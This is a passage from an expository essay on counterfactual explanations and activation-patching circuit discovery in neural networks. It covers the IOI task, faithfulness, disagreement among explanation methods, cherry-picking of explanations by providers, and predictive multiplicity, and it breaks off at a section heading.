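# Many valid counterfactual explanations, many circuits: how the choice of contrast shapes explanations of neural networks

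## Counterfactual explanations, corrupted inputs and circuits

A counterfactual explanation states how an input would have to differ for a machine-learning model to give another output. If a bank's classifier rejects a loan application, the explanation tells the applicant what income would have led to approval. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks also use altered inputs. They run a language model on a prompt and on a changed version of it, then copy parts of one computation into the other to see how the answer changes. The parts that affect the answer form a circuit, a small piece of the network that the researchers believe carries out one behaviour.

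Counterfactual explanations and circuit analyses that use corrupted inputs both compare the input a model received with one it might have received. Someone has to choose this alternative, usually from many. Different choices can lead to different explanations, but explanations can also differ when the alternative is the same.

### Explaining a decision by a changed input

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, as part of a legal argument over whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They thought that a person who receives an unfavourable decision needs to understand it, to have grounds for contesting it and to know what to change next time, and that none of this requires knowing how the algorithm works. In their example, a lender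 refuses an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 and would have made an offer at £45,000. The general form is that the model returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values; had those variables taken other values, with everything else unchanged, it would have returned *p*′. Such a statement describes how the output depends on the input, without describing the model's internals or requiring causal knowledge of the world. If a lending model favoured Capricorns, a birthday in early January would be a valid counterfactual explanation, even though the model would be unreasonable.

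Any changed input that gets the desired output is a valid counterfactual, and one loan refusal can have many, such as an income of £45,000, an income of £60,000, or perhaps the old income with a smaller loan. To choose among them, Wachter and colleagues borrowed the "closest possible world" from philosophy. Their ideal explanation alters the values as little as possible, and software that produces counterfactuals usually looks for it by minimising some distance from the original input. But Wachter and colleagues also wrote that in many situations several diverse counterfactuals would tell a person more than the single closest one, since the smallest change may be one that the person cannot make. They noted that philosophers have long debated how to measure distance between possible worlds without agreeing, and they left the choice of measure to the particular case.

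The question behind such an explanation has an older literature. Bas van Fraassen, in his book *The Scientific Image* (1980), made the set of alternatives part of a why-question's meaning, and another philosopher of science, Peter Lipton, called the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the social-science evidence and concluded that people seldom ask "why P?" and nearly always mean "why P rather than Q?", even when they leave Q unspoken. Why did Elizabeth open the door? "Because she was hot" will do if the foil is leaving the door shut. It fails if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would have explained that just as well. (Some philosophers dissent: Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, for whom a plain "why P?" asked out of curiosity needs no foil.)

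*Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023) connects the two literatures by treating a counterfactual explanation as the answer to "why this output and not that one?". The foil is the alternative output, in this case an approved loan, while the counterfactual is the alternative input, the £45,000 income. If there are only two possible outputs, the foil is the one the model didn't give, but if there are more, someone has to specify it.

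### A network as a graph, and the IOI task

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a network does by its internal workings. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the field's modern form to Circuits, a research programme that Olah and colleagues set out in 2020 and later work extended to language models.

Those models are mostly transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. Attention heads move information between positions, and MLP blocks, which are small multilayer networks, process each position separately. Every head and block reads from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. This lets Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) represent the whole model as a directed graph in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, with heads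 and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge from one node to another that reads its output. A circuit is a subgraph that carries out some behaviour. Bayat Makou and colleagues define it operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance, which allows several subgraphs to qualify.

The standard test case is the indirect object identification (IOI) task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, sentences in which one person hands something to another. The model has to supply the recipient's name. Three forms of the prompt come up often.

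| Prompt form | Example | Right completion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Roles swapped | John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John |
| Three different names | Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to | none |

Researchers use "ABC" for sentences with three different names, but they construct these sentences in two ways. Wang and colleagues replaced all the names with three unrelated ones. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) keep John and Mary in place and change only the name in the second clause, for instance to Bob. Comparing circuits across papers therefore requires knowing which version each paper used.

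Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit (the raw score that the model turns into a probability) than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. The average gap between the two logits was 3.56. Wang and colleagues attributed most of this performance to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. The main path runs through three of these classes. Duplicate token heads respond to the second "John" and output the position of the first. S-inhibition heads, where S is the subject of the sentence, use that signal to make later heads attend less to "John". Name mover heads then copy the remaining name.

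### Patching and faithfulness

Researchers find such heads mainly by activation patching, which replaces a component's activation (the numbers it outputs on a given input) with its value from another run and measures the change in the model's output. For example, the experimenter can run the model on the original IOI prompt (the clean run) and on the same prompt with the roles swapped (the corrupted run), saving every activation from both. In the patched run, the model processes one of the two prompts again, but the experimenter overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the other prompt and lets everything downstream recompute. If the gap between "Mary" and "John" changes, that component carries some of the difference between the prompts.

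The overwriting can go in either direction. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two are not symmetric. Suppose a component C works only if A and B both feed it the right signal. Corrupting either one breaks the output, so noising finds both. Restoring only one doesn't repair the output, so denoising finds neither. Now suppose C needs only one of the two. Restoring either repairs the output, so denoising finds both, but if only one is corrupted the other still does the job, so noising finds neither. Heimersheim and Nanda expect both arrangements in real transformers. A later head that depends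 on an earlier one behaves like the first, and a pair of redundant heads behaves like the second. Two researchers using identical prompts can therefore identify different components if one uses noising and the other denoising.

Wang and colleagues built their circuit by hand, working backwards from the output and patching only particular paths between components. Newer methods automate the search. ACDC, which Bayat Makou and colleagues used, works through the edges of the graph and deletes those whose patching changes the output least.

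Once there is a candidate circuit, the check is to leave it alone and replace the activations of everything else. Faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour survives this. Mueller and colleagues write it as a ratio:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *N* is the full network, *C* is the network with everything outside the circuit replaced, ∅ is the network with every component replaced, and *m* measures the behaviour, normally as a logit difference such as that between "Mary" and "John". A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the fully replaced network and 1 if it reproduces the full model's logit difference. It can score above 1 if it leaves out heads that lower the logit difference, as some heads in GPT-2 small do.

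Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure, the difference between the model's score and the circuit's. Their circuit came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it kept 87 percent of the performance. That percentage is not quite *f*, because it doesn't include what the fully replaced network would score. If that score were a hypothetical 0.5, *f* would be 2.60 divided by 3.06, or 0.85. The result also depends on the replacement values. Wang and colleagues replaced each component's activation with its average over prompts with three different names, and other studies use other values.

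### Different questions and different answers

The search for a counterfactual explanation starts from the foil and looks for a changed input that produces it. In circuit discovery, the researcher chooses the changed input first, then identifies which parts of the network transmit the difference to the output. A component with the same activation on both prompts can never appear in the result, because replacing a number with itself changes nothing. This is why Mueller and colleagues remark that the counterfactual input "defines the task to a large extent".

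A patching experiment also has a foil, usually implicit in the metric. If the metric compares "Mary" with "John", the foil is "John". The swapped prompt makes the model answer "John", so it is a valid counterfactual for the question "why Mary rather than John?". A prompt about Alice, Bob and Charlie is not, because it gives the model no reason to answer "John". Researchers still use such prompts because they want a corrupted input that removes the information the task depends on, and they don't require it to produce the foil.

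The contrast consists of an original input, the corrupted input or other replacement value paired with it, and the foil. Changing the contrast may change the circuit. This is contrast-dependent plurality, in which the circuits differ because the questions differ, so they need not conflict. For example, six legs can explain why a classifier labelled a picture a beetle rather than a spider, but not why it chose beetle over bee. The second choice needs a different explanation, which does not contradict the first.

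Same-contrast multiplicity occurs when several different circuits are all faithful under the same contrast. Wang and colleagues describe how this can arise when a model runs two separate circuits in parallel and gives the right answer if either succeeds. Each circuit is then faithful without the other, and the two need not share any components. GPT-2 small shows signs of this. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because backup heads took over the copying. A smaller circuit without those backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did.

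Wang and colleagues wanted a circuit to be complete as well as faithful, meaning that it should still match the model when the same parts are removed from both. Neither circuit in the side-by-side example is complete, because removing all of one circuit's parts leaves nothing of that circuit, while the model still works using the other. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, expect a circuit that is both faithful and complete to be "relatively unique". That may well be right, but completeness is hard to achieve. When Wang and colleagues searched for the sets of heads whose removal would make their own circuit and the model differ most, they found differences of up to 3.09, on a scale where the intact model scores 3.56.

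Counterfactual explanations divide in the same way. Wachter and colleagues noted in 2017 that several counterfactuals can exist because there are several desirable outcomes and because there may be several routes to each. Each desirable outcome is a different foil and so raises a different question, while the routes to one outcome are different answers to the same question.

The Rashomon effect in statistics is closely related to the single-question case. Breiman (2001) used the term for the existence of many different models with about the same error on the same data. He named it after a film in which witnesses to a death agree on the facts but tell very different stories. Choosing five predictors out of 30 gives about 140,000 possible regressions, and Breiman observed that many of them generally come within 1 percent of the best. He gave three such equations that shared hardly any variables.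 He also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions, each giving a different picture of the data with about the same test error. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that a modeller could not tell which model had generated the data.

The effect of changing the corrupted input on a circuit is easy to confuse with variation between runs, because a researcher who changes the input also reruns the discovery method. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their extraction three times for each model and type of input and got structurally different circuits from run to run. So if two corruption schemes yield different circuits, only the part of the difference that exceeds what repeated runs under a single scheme would produce depends on the contrast.

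## Why one decision has many valid counterfactuals, and how far methods disagree

Software that produces counterfactual explanations has to search for changed inputs, and whoever writes it has to decide what counts as a good one. Wachter and colleagues expressed the search as a formula closely related to the one for training a classifier. In training, the computer adjusts the model's weights *w* until the outputs fit the known labels. To find a counterfactual, it leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input:

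$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\big(f_w(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here *x* is the original input, *x*′ the changed one, *f* the model, *y*′ the output the person wanted and *d* a measure of distance. The squared term grows as the model's output on *x*′ moves away from the target, and the distance term grows as *x*′ moves away from *x*. λ sets how much the target matters. In practice the program finds the best *x*′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the solution is good enough.

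The formula has no definite answer until someone supplies the target, the distance measure and a starting point for the search. The target is the foil expressed as a number, and it is harder to choose than it looks. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that a lender sets an interest rate as well as approving or rejecting the loan. A borrower who would only accept a low rate learns nothing useful from hearing what would have got her a loan at a high one.

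The starting point matters because a neural network's output can rise and fall many times as the input changes. A search that moves step by step can stop at a local minimum, where no small step improves the input, even though a better one exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search from several random starting points and kept the best result. They added that the other results could serve as diverse explanations. The distance measure has the largest effect on the result.

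### A loan with three ways to succeed

Suppose a lender approves a loan if 0.5 × income + savings − 0.5 × debt is at least 30, with all amounts in thousands. An applicant with an income of 40, savings of 5 and a debt of 10 scores 20 + 5 − 5 = 20, so the lender refuses. Each of these changes would have brought the score to exactly 30:

| Change | Total change | Total change, each amount divided by its typical spread |
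|---|---|---|
| Income from 40 to 60 | 20 | 1 |
| Savings from 5 to 15 | 10 | 2 |
| Debt from 10 to 0, savings from 5 to 10 | 15 | 2 |

All three are valid counterfactuals, and so is any other combination that adds 10 points. If distance means the total amount of money that must change, the savings explanation is the closest. But incomes usually vary more than savings do, so 10 more in savings may be a bigger step than 20 more in income. Suppose the typical spread among the lender's customers is 20 for income, 5 for savings and 10 for debt. Dividing each change by its spread makes the income explanation the closest.

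Measuring distance by the sum of the squared raw changes penalises one large change more than several small ones, so the closest counterfactual changes every feature a little, moving income to 43.3, savings to 11.7 and debt to 6.7. Counting altered features instead ties the income and savings explanations, because each changes one feature.

Wachter and colleagues recommended adding up the absolute changes, after dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation (how far a typical person lies from the middle value). This puts features on a common scale and tends to leave most of them unchanged, which makes for short explanations. They showed the difference on data about law students, using a small neural network that predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and law school entrance exam score. Each counterfactual described what would have given a student an average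 prediction. For one white student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, plain squared distance produced a counterfactual with a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4, while the recommended measure left the grade average alone and lowered the exam score to 34. Grade averages span only a few points, so even a huge change in them counted as small under the plain measure, which gave another student a grade average of 8.4.

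Rescaling removes absurdities like that one, but the scale still comes from other people's data. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data make a year in the same job equivalent to $5,000 of income, and a competitor whose data make it equivalent to $10,000. The two could give the same person different explanations. In the loan example, if a second lender uses the same rule but its customers' savings have a typical spread of 20, the savings explanation has a rescaled distance of 0.5 and ranks first again, although neither the applicant nor the rule has changed.

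Barocas and colleagues think it is sensible to measure a change by how much money, effort or time it would take the person. This differs from one person to the next, and the lender seldom knows it. Features also don't change one at a time in real life. Someone who is advised to earn more and moves to a better-paid job also resets their length of employment to zero, and may be refused again for that reason.

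### Closeness, plausibility and the search itself

The closest counterfactual may describe a person who could not exist. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) divides methods into sparse and data-supported. Sparse methods return the nearest input that gets the desired output, while data-supported methods return the nearest such input that could plausibly occur in the population.

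Pawelczyk and colleagues give the example of a borrower who had been 30 to 59 days late with a payment three times and more than 90 days late four times, but never 60 to 89 days late. In one sparse method's counterfactual, the borrower was 30 to 59 days late only twice, but 60 to 89 days late twice instead of never. In another's, the borrower had −0.13 real estate loans. The data-supported method, which used a neural network trained to reproduce realistic borrowers, produced a counterfactual with no late payments and almost the same income. This is coherent advice, though harder to follow. The data-supported counterfactual must be at least as far from the original as the sparse one, because the method chooses from a smaller set. Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that it is less than twice as far if the model of realistic borrowers is perfect, and they expect a larger gap in practice.

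Even two programs with the same goal can return different results, because checking every possible input takes too long and each program uses its own shortcut. Some start from a real person in the data who got the desired output. Others use a genetic algorithm to combine and select candidates. One version of DiCE, a widely used program, searches randomly. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes how this version replaces one feature with a value from another person in the data, then tries two features, then three, and stops at the first change that works. A different random seed can produce a different explanation.

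Choosing a different target outcome changes the question, but rerunning the search with a different random seed doesn't. It is less clear whether changing the distance measure or requiring plausibility does. Every valid counterfactual in the loan example answers "why refused rather than approved?", so the three are rival answers to that question. But "what is the least money I would have needed?" and "what is the smallest step by the standards of other customers?" are narrower questions, and each has its own best answer. People who ask for an explanation rarely say which question they mean, so the software's author chooses for them.

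### How far ten methods disagree

The largest measurement of the effect described here is by Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, first released as a preprint in 2023. They trained a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and a neural network on each of 40 tabular data sets with two possible outcomes. They then used 12 methods to explain both models' predictions for 200 cases per data set, producing 192,000 explanations. Ten of the methods produce counterfactuals. The other two are SHAP, which scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and Anchors, which finds a rule that is enough to determine the prediction.

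In one case from census data, a model predicts that a 26-year-old widow does not earn more than $50,000 a year. One method changed only her capital gains, from nothing to $8,614. DiCE changed her age to 50 and her capital gains to $28,533. SEDC changed her sex, age, education and marital status, which produced a never-married man listed as a "wife". One of the ten methods found no counterfactual.

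Brughmans and colleagues count a feature as part of an explanation if the counterfactual changes it, whatever the size of the change. For each case, they then ask what someone could do if they had all the explanations and could pick one. *Relative feature exclusion* is the share of features that at least one explanation leaves out, and *relative feature span* is the share that at least one explanation includes. They average both measures over the 200 cases and then over the data sets.

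| Methods to choose from | Features one could leave out (random forest / neural network) | Features one could include (random forest / neural network) |
|---|---|---|
| Four that only minimise change | 97.0% / 97.8% | 37.4% / 35.6% |
| Six that also aim at plausibility | 98.6% / 98.4% | 57.5% / 59.2% |
| All ten counterfactual methods | 99.6% / 99.6% | 62.1% / 63.3% |
| All ten plus SHAP and Anchors | 99.9% / 99.8% | 73.9% / 72.8% |

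Someone choosing among ten methods could keep almost any single feature out of an explanation (99.6 percent of them) and could include about three in five. Much of that ability to exclude features doesn't depend on having a choice of methods. The method that makes the fewest changes alters about 15 percent of the features on average, so it alone leaves out about 85 percent, though other methods alter up to about 74 percent. Having ten methods makes it possible to exclude most of the remaining 15 percent, which is where a feature such as sex is likely to be if the model relies on it. The 99.6 percent figure also covers only one feature at a time. Keeping out sex, race and marital status all at once is harder, and the study does not measure how often it is possible.

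Brughmans and colleagues compared pairs of methods by the share of one method's changed features that the other leaves unchanged. This share depends on the direction of the comparison. With the random forest, a method called CBR left unchanged 87 percent of the features that another, GeCo, changed, but GeCo left unchanged only 29 percent of the features that CBR changed, because GeCo changes far more features. They also report a symmetrical measure based on the Jaccard index, which is the number of features that both methods change divided by the number that at least one changes. Researchers use the same index to compare circuits.

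The four methods that only try to minimise change are the most useful to compare because their goals are the most similar. Two of them are versions of one program, NICE, which Brughmans and Martens helped to write, and these share 81 percent of their features on the random forest. Every other pair among the four shares between 17 and 33 percent. Similar goals therefore did not produce similar explanations unless the search procedure was similar too. Part of this gap still comes from the definition of "smallest", though, because some of the four minimise the number of changes and others minimise their size.

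Brughmans and colleagues found that the disagreement depends on the type of method. Methods that aim for plausibility change more features, so a person choosing among their explanations has more features to include. There are also six of these methods and only four others, which would widen the choice even if the methods were otherwise alike. The type of classifier hardly matters, and the results for random forests and neural networks correlate at more than 99 percent.

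The data set matters a great deal, with spans for the ten methods running from about 20 percent to 100 percent, but neither the number of features nor the accuracy of the model predicts the result. Their tables do show one pattern that they don't discuss. With the random forest, the six data sets with a span of 100 percent contain only numerical measurements, while the two lowest, both about chess endgames, contain only categories. Several of the methods borrow values from a real neighbour, and two people rarely match exactly on a continuous measurement. Since a tiny change counts as much as a large one, some of the measured span probably comes from trivial differences. (A data set on spam emails is an exception, as it is entirely numerical and has a span of only 36 percent.)

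Explanations can disagree without any of them being false. Brughmans and colleagues stress that following any valid counterfactual does change the prediction, and they interpret high disagreement as a sign that one explanation cannot convey the whole decision. Disagreement becomes a problem when one party chooses which part of the decision the other sees.

### Who gains from the choice

A single counterfactual can leave out a variable that the network uses, as the law-student network shows. The counterfactuals for the black students in the example changed race to white under every distance measure that Wachter and colleagues tried, but those for the white students left race unchanged, although the network was the same. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is no evidence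 that it didn't.

Barocas and colleagues argue that partial explanation therefore gives the decision-maker power. Explanations are supposed to return some control to the person affected, but someone has to choose what to disclose, how hard each change would be and which outcome to aim at, and neither the law nor the technical proposals provide rules for these choices. A lender could explain how to get the interest rate it thinks is right for the customer, or the one that earns it the most. They add that methods designed to find the easiest changes may hide that a decision depended largely on something the person can't change. They suggest exploring a legal duty on lenders to act in the interest of the person receiving the explanation, like the duty a lawyer owes a client.

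*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes how a provider could deliberately exploit this freedom. The provider could tamper with the training data, the model or the input, but it doesn't need to, because after the model has made its decision it can still switch methods, change a method's settings, or rerun a random method until it gets an explanation it likes. DiCE accepts a list of the features it may change, so removing sex from the list guarantees that no explanation will mention it. In one case from Australian credit data, three methods gave different explanations, all of them correct statements about the model. SEDC changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, DiCE changed only other investments, and a third method changed all 14 features, including sex.

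Goethals and colleagues describe three kinds of motive. A company may want to avoid liability, for instance by hiding discrimination (researchers call this fairwashing) or by shifting blame for an accident. It may want to promote its own beliefs, or to discourage applicants it doesn't want by giving them explanations that are harder to act on than those it gives others. It may also want money. For example, an employer's explanation that an applicant should have known the programming language Python could come with an advertisement for a Python course. Goethals and colleagues constructed these scenarios and document no company doing any of this. The Brughmans study adds evidence that the means to act on such motives exist.

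### Defining and detecting cherry-picking

Hinns and colleagues turned the worry into a definition that one can test. Let *F* be the set of models the provider considered and *A* the set of explanation methods, with each random seed counting as a separate method. The admissible explanations for a person *x* are everything that these can produce:

$$\mathcal{E}_{F,A}(x) = \{A_f(x) : f \in F,\ A \in A\}$$

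A utility function *u* scores each explanation, for example by how few features it changes, and a fixed rule breaks ties. The provider cherry-picks if it returns any explanation other than the top-ranked one in this set.

The definition works only if the provider chose a reasonable ranking before seeing the results. Otherwise a bank could adopt a ranking that puts every explanation involving gender last, return the top-ranked explanation every time, and never count as cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues say they assume a sound ranking fixed in advance, but they leave open what makes a ranking sound.

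Hinns and colleagues show how easily a provider can hide an unwelcome explanation by choosing how to rank counterfactuals. In their example, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 is refused a loan. One counterfactual changes her income to €28,000 and her gender to male. Another keeps her gender but raises her income to €26,000, makes her job permanent and adds a year to her age. Ranking by the number of changed features favours the explanation that mentions gender, which changes two features rather than three. Ranking by straight-line distance, with every feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1, narrowly favours the other, whose distance is 1.025 rather than 1.044. Both rankings are reasonable, so a provider who has seen both results can choose the one that favours its preferred explanation and claim to have used that ranking all along. Hinns and colleagues call such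 concealment omittance.

What an auditor can find out depends on how much the provider discloses. In one test on the census data, a fictional provider called Bob fully disclosed the model, code, seeds and ranking. He ran DiCE with ten seeds on each of ten people and claimed to return the closest counterfactual, but he avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor caught him by rerunning the code and finding closer counterfactuals than the ones he had returned.

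Bob then claimed instead that he returned the counterfactual with the fewest changes. The auditor checked the same ten people and found nothing wrong. Many counterfactuals change the same number of features, so Bob could nearly always find one that avoided the sensitive features and still tied for the fewest changes. When the auditor checked 100 people, it found eight cases in which a better explanation existed. Detection worked when the declared ranking separated the candidates sharply, but failed when the ranking left many ties and the sample was small.

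If the provider does not disclose its seeds, the auditor has to judge whether the explanations look suspicious on average. Hinns and colleagues tested this by running DiCE on a random forest with 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the explanation method, each time with and without a ban on changing sensitive features. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the explanations made under the ban had fewer changes on average. This can happen even though the ban removes options, because DiCE stops at the first change that works and a narrower search sometimes finds one sooner. In those cases, an auditor looking for unusually poor explanations would miss the manipulation and might even rate the manipulated explanations higher.

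Hinns and colleagues prove that an auditor who has only the explanations cannot tell whether they were cherry-picked if nothing limits the models and methods the provider might have used, because any explanation could have come from some combination of them. An auditor can prove cherry-picking by finding one better alternative, but would have to check every alternative to rule it out.

Knowing what kind of model the provider used partly solves this problem. Suppose the provider claims to use a linear model, in which more income always pushes the decision in the same direction. If it tells women that they needed to earn more than €50,000 and tells otherwise identical men that they needed to earn less, the claim is false, because no linear model could have produced both explanations.

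The impossibility proof is general, but the experiments use only one data set, one type of model, and mostly one program that makes little effort to find the best answer. If a method always returned the true optimum under a declared distance, a provider would find it much harder to pass off a deliberate choice as ordinary variation, but could still try several distance measures and declare one afterwards.

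### Giving the person the whole set

The usual reply is that having many explanations is a problem only if someone else chooses among them. Goethals and colleagues follow Bordt and others in distinguishing cooperative settings, where everyone wants the same thing, from adversarial ones. Engineers debugging their own company's model gain from seeing many counterfactuals, since each may expose a different fault. A refused borrower and a bank have opposed interests, but Goethals and colleagues accept that the borrower can still gain if the bank provides several explanations. In the loan example, someone expecting an inheritance would care about savings, and someone expecting a promotion would care about income. If the lender gave both of them the full list, it wouldn't need to guess which explanation each could use. A list that included a change of gender would also show the applicant that there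 was something to contest.

This is a good reply, and it is why several methods now produce diverse sets on purpose, but Brughmans and colleagues raise two difficulties. A complete list may be too long to understand, and it may give away the model, as Barocas and colleagues also argue. In the loan example, the three explanations given to one applicant each describe an input with a score of exactly 30. Anyone who knows that the rule is linear can fit a plane through these three points and recover the whole rule, including the threshold and the fact that savings count twice as much as income, while debt counts against the applicant as much as income counts in favour. Real models have more features and are seldom linear, so copying one would take many more explanations, but a lender with thousands of customers gives out many more.

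Someone still has to decide which counterfactuals to list, because the loan example alone has infinitely many valid ones. Whether it is better to show a selection, combine explanations or prescribe a standard method is a separate question. The reply establishes that the harm comes from the combination of many valid answers, opposed interests and one party in control, and that removing any one of these would remove most of the harm.

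### When the model itself could have been another

So far the model has stayed fixed, apart from some changes of seed, but the lender could often have trained a different model that was just as accurate. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) reports that Marx and colleagues named this predictive multiplicity, where competing models for the same prediction problem give conflicting predictions. This is Breiman's Rashomon effect applied to individual decisions, and it adds a separate reason for explanations to differ.

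Suppose a second rule fits the lender's past loans equally well. It approves an applicant if 0.5 × income + 0.5 × savings − 0.5 × debt is at least 25. The applicant from the earlier example scores 17.5 and fails under this rule too. Raising income to 60 brings the score to 27.5, enough to pass, and paying off the debt while raising savings to 10 gives exactly 25. Raising savings to 15, the closest change in plain money under the original rule, gives only 22.5. If the lender switched to the second rule while the applicant was saving, she would be refused again despite following the advice.

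Pawelczyk and colleagues tested how often this happens on two credit datasets, with 10 and 23 features. They produced counterfactuals for one model and then checked whether other models with nearly the same error rate (within 0.05) would also approve them. They did this both with models of the same type and across types, testing counterfactuals from linear models on random forests and the reverse. Other models approved the data-supported method's counterfactuals more often than those of either sparse method, except when counterfactuals from a random forest were tested on linear models with the 23-feature data.

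The likely reason is that a sparse counterfactual stops as soon as it crosses the original model's decision boundary, and another model's boundary may lie slightly further on. A data-supported counterfactual ends up among people whom the model approves and who did repay, and equally accurate models tend to agree about such people. On both data sets, however, data-supported counterfactuals required larger changes, both in total across all features and for the feature hardest to change.

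Pawelczyk and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the average size of the smallest change that satisfies two models at once. One term in it is the average gap between the two models' scores for people whom at least one of them rejects, so the models' agreement on those people matters more than their overall similarity. Work on the problem continues, for example in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025).

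Brughmans and colleagues found that explanation methods disagreed with each other about as much on random forests as on neural networks. The two classifiers could still have given the same person different explanations. Hinns and colleagues come closer to comparing the effects of the model and the explanation method directly. In their runs, changing the model's seed affected the average number of changed features less than changing the explanation method's seed did. That result is for one program with a large random element, though, and the model's seed could matter more for a method that always finds the closest counterfactual.

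A lender can honour several explanations if all are valid for one fixed model, but if the model changes, advice that was correct when given can become worthless. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended change gets the loan even if the lender has since retrained its model.

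## How the corrupted input sets the question a circuit answers

A researcher looking for a circuit chooses the changed input, or a substitute for it, before the search begins, whereas software that explains a refused loan searches for the changed input itself. Every method of supplying replacement values erases some information and keeps the rest, and patching can only find the parts of the network that carry the erased information.

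### What each replacement deletes and keeps

One activation can carry several facts about a prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda take a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations encode that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows where the model stores the language, and patching from "The Louvre is in" shows which parts process the landmark. Neither experiment can find a part that recognises statements about locations, because all three prompts are such statements.

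The crudest replacement is zero, which needs no second prompt. Setting a component's activation to zero erases everything it contributes, including whatever is the same for every prompt. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results on the IOI task. They point out that zero is arbitrary and that later parts of the network may rely on a component's average output as a fixed offset. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), a circuit needed more components to maintain its performance with zero replacements than with average ones. Researchers still use zeros, but they often check the results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026), for example, uses zeros in its main experiments and then reruns them with averages.

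Averaging over a reference set of prompts removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant. If a head outputs the name of a person, averaging over many prompts erases which name it is but keeps the fact that it is a name. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. Ordinary IOI prompts all contain a repeated name, so their average would have kept the fact that a name is repeated, which helps with the task. They also averaged separately within each sentence template, since the word at a given position may be a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. An average can also be a value that no prompt produces. If a component's activations lie on a circle, their average can fall in the empty centre.

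An experimenter can corrupt the input instead of the component by adding noise (random numbers) to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the words when they enter the model. Running the model on these noisy embeddings gives the corrupted run. How much information survives depends on the amount of noise, and Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less than the original experiments used, the model can still give the right answer. Noise also provides no foil, because the noisy prompt has no particular right answer to compare with the original one. Replacing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in", the main example in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), does provide one, since "Paris" can be compared with "Rome".

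Activations from another prompt allow the most control, because the experimenter decides which words to change. Heimersheim and Nanda work through the possibilities for the sentence in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives something away:

- If Mary gives it away instead, the right answer changes to "John", who is also in a different place in the sentence from the original right answer.
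- If the sentence starts with "Mary and John" and Mary is the giver, the right answer again changes to "John", but it still comes second, so patching traces the name and not its position.
- If Alice is the giver, no name appears twice, and patching finds the parts that respond to the repetition.
- Changing all three names alters everything that matters to the task.

They recommend small changes for exploring a network, and broad ones for confirming a finished circuit.

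The same rule applies when the replacement is an average or an activation from another prompt. The replacement removes only the information that differs between the original prompt and the replacement's source. For example, comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find components that handle Merkel or Biden, but not components that only represent that the answer must be a country.

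A replacement can also add information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two effects of ablating, or disabling, a component. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the prompt, while spoofing gives the rest of the network false information. A spoofed network may treat the prompt as if it were a different one, or it may receive signals that contradict each other in ways that never occurred in training and produce nonsense. Li and Janson propose replacing each component's output with the constant that harms the model least, on the grounds that any further harm from another constant must come from spoofing. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, this constant did 11 percent as much damage as zeros. The method tests how well the model could do without a component, which differs from testing what separates "Mary"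 from "John".

### A network with three parts

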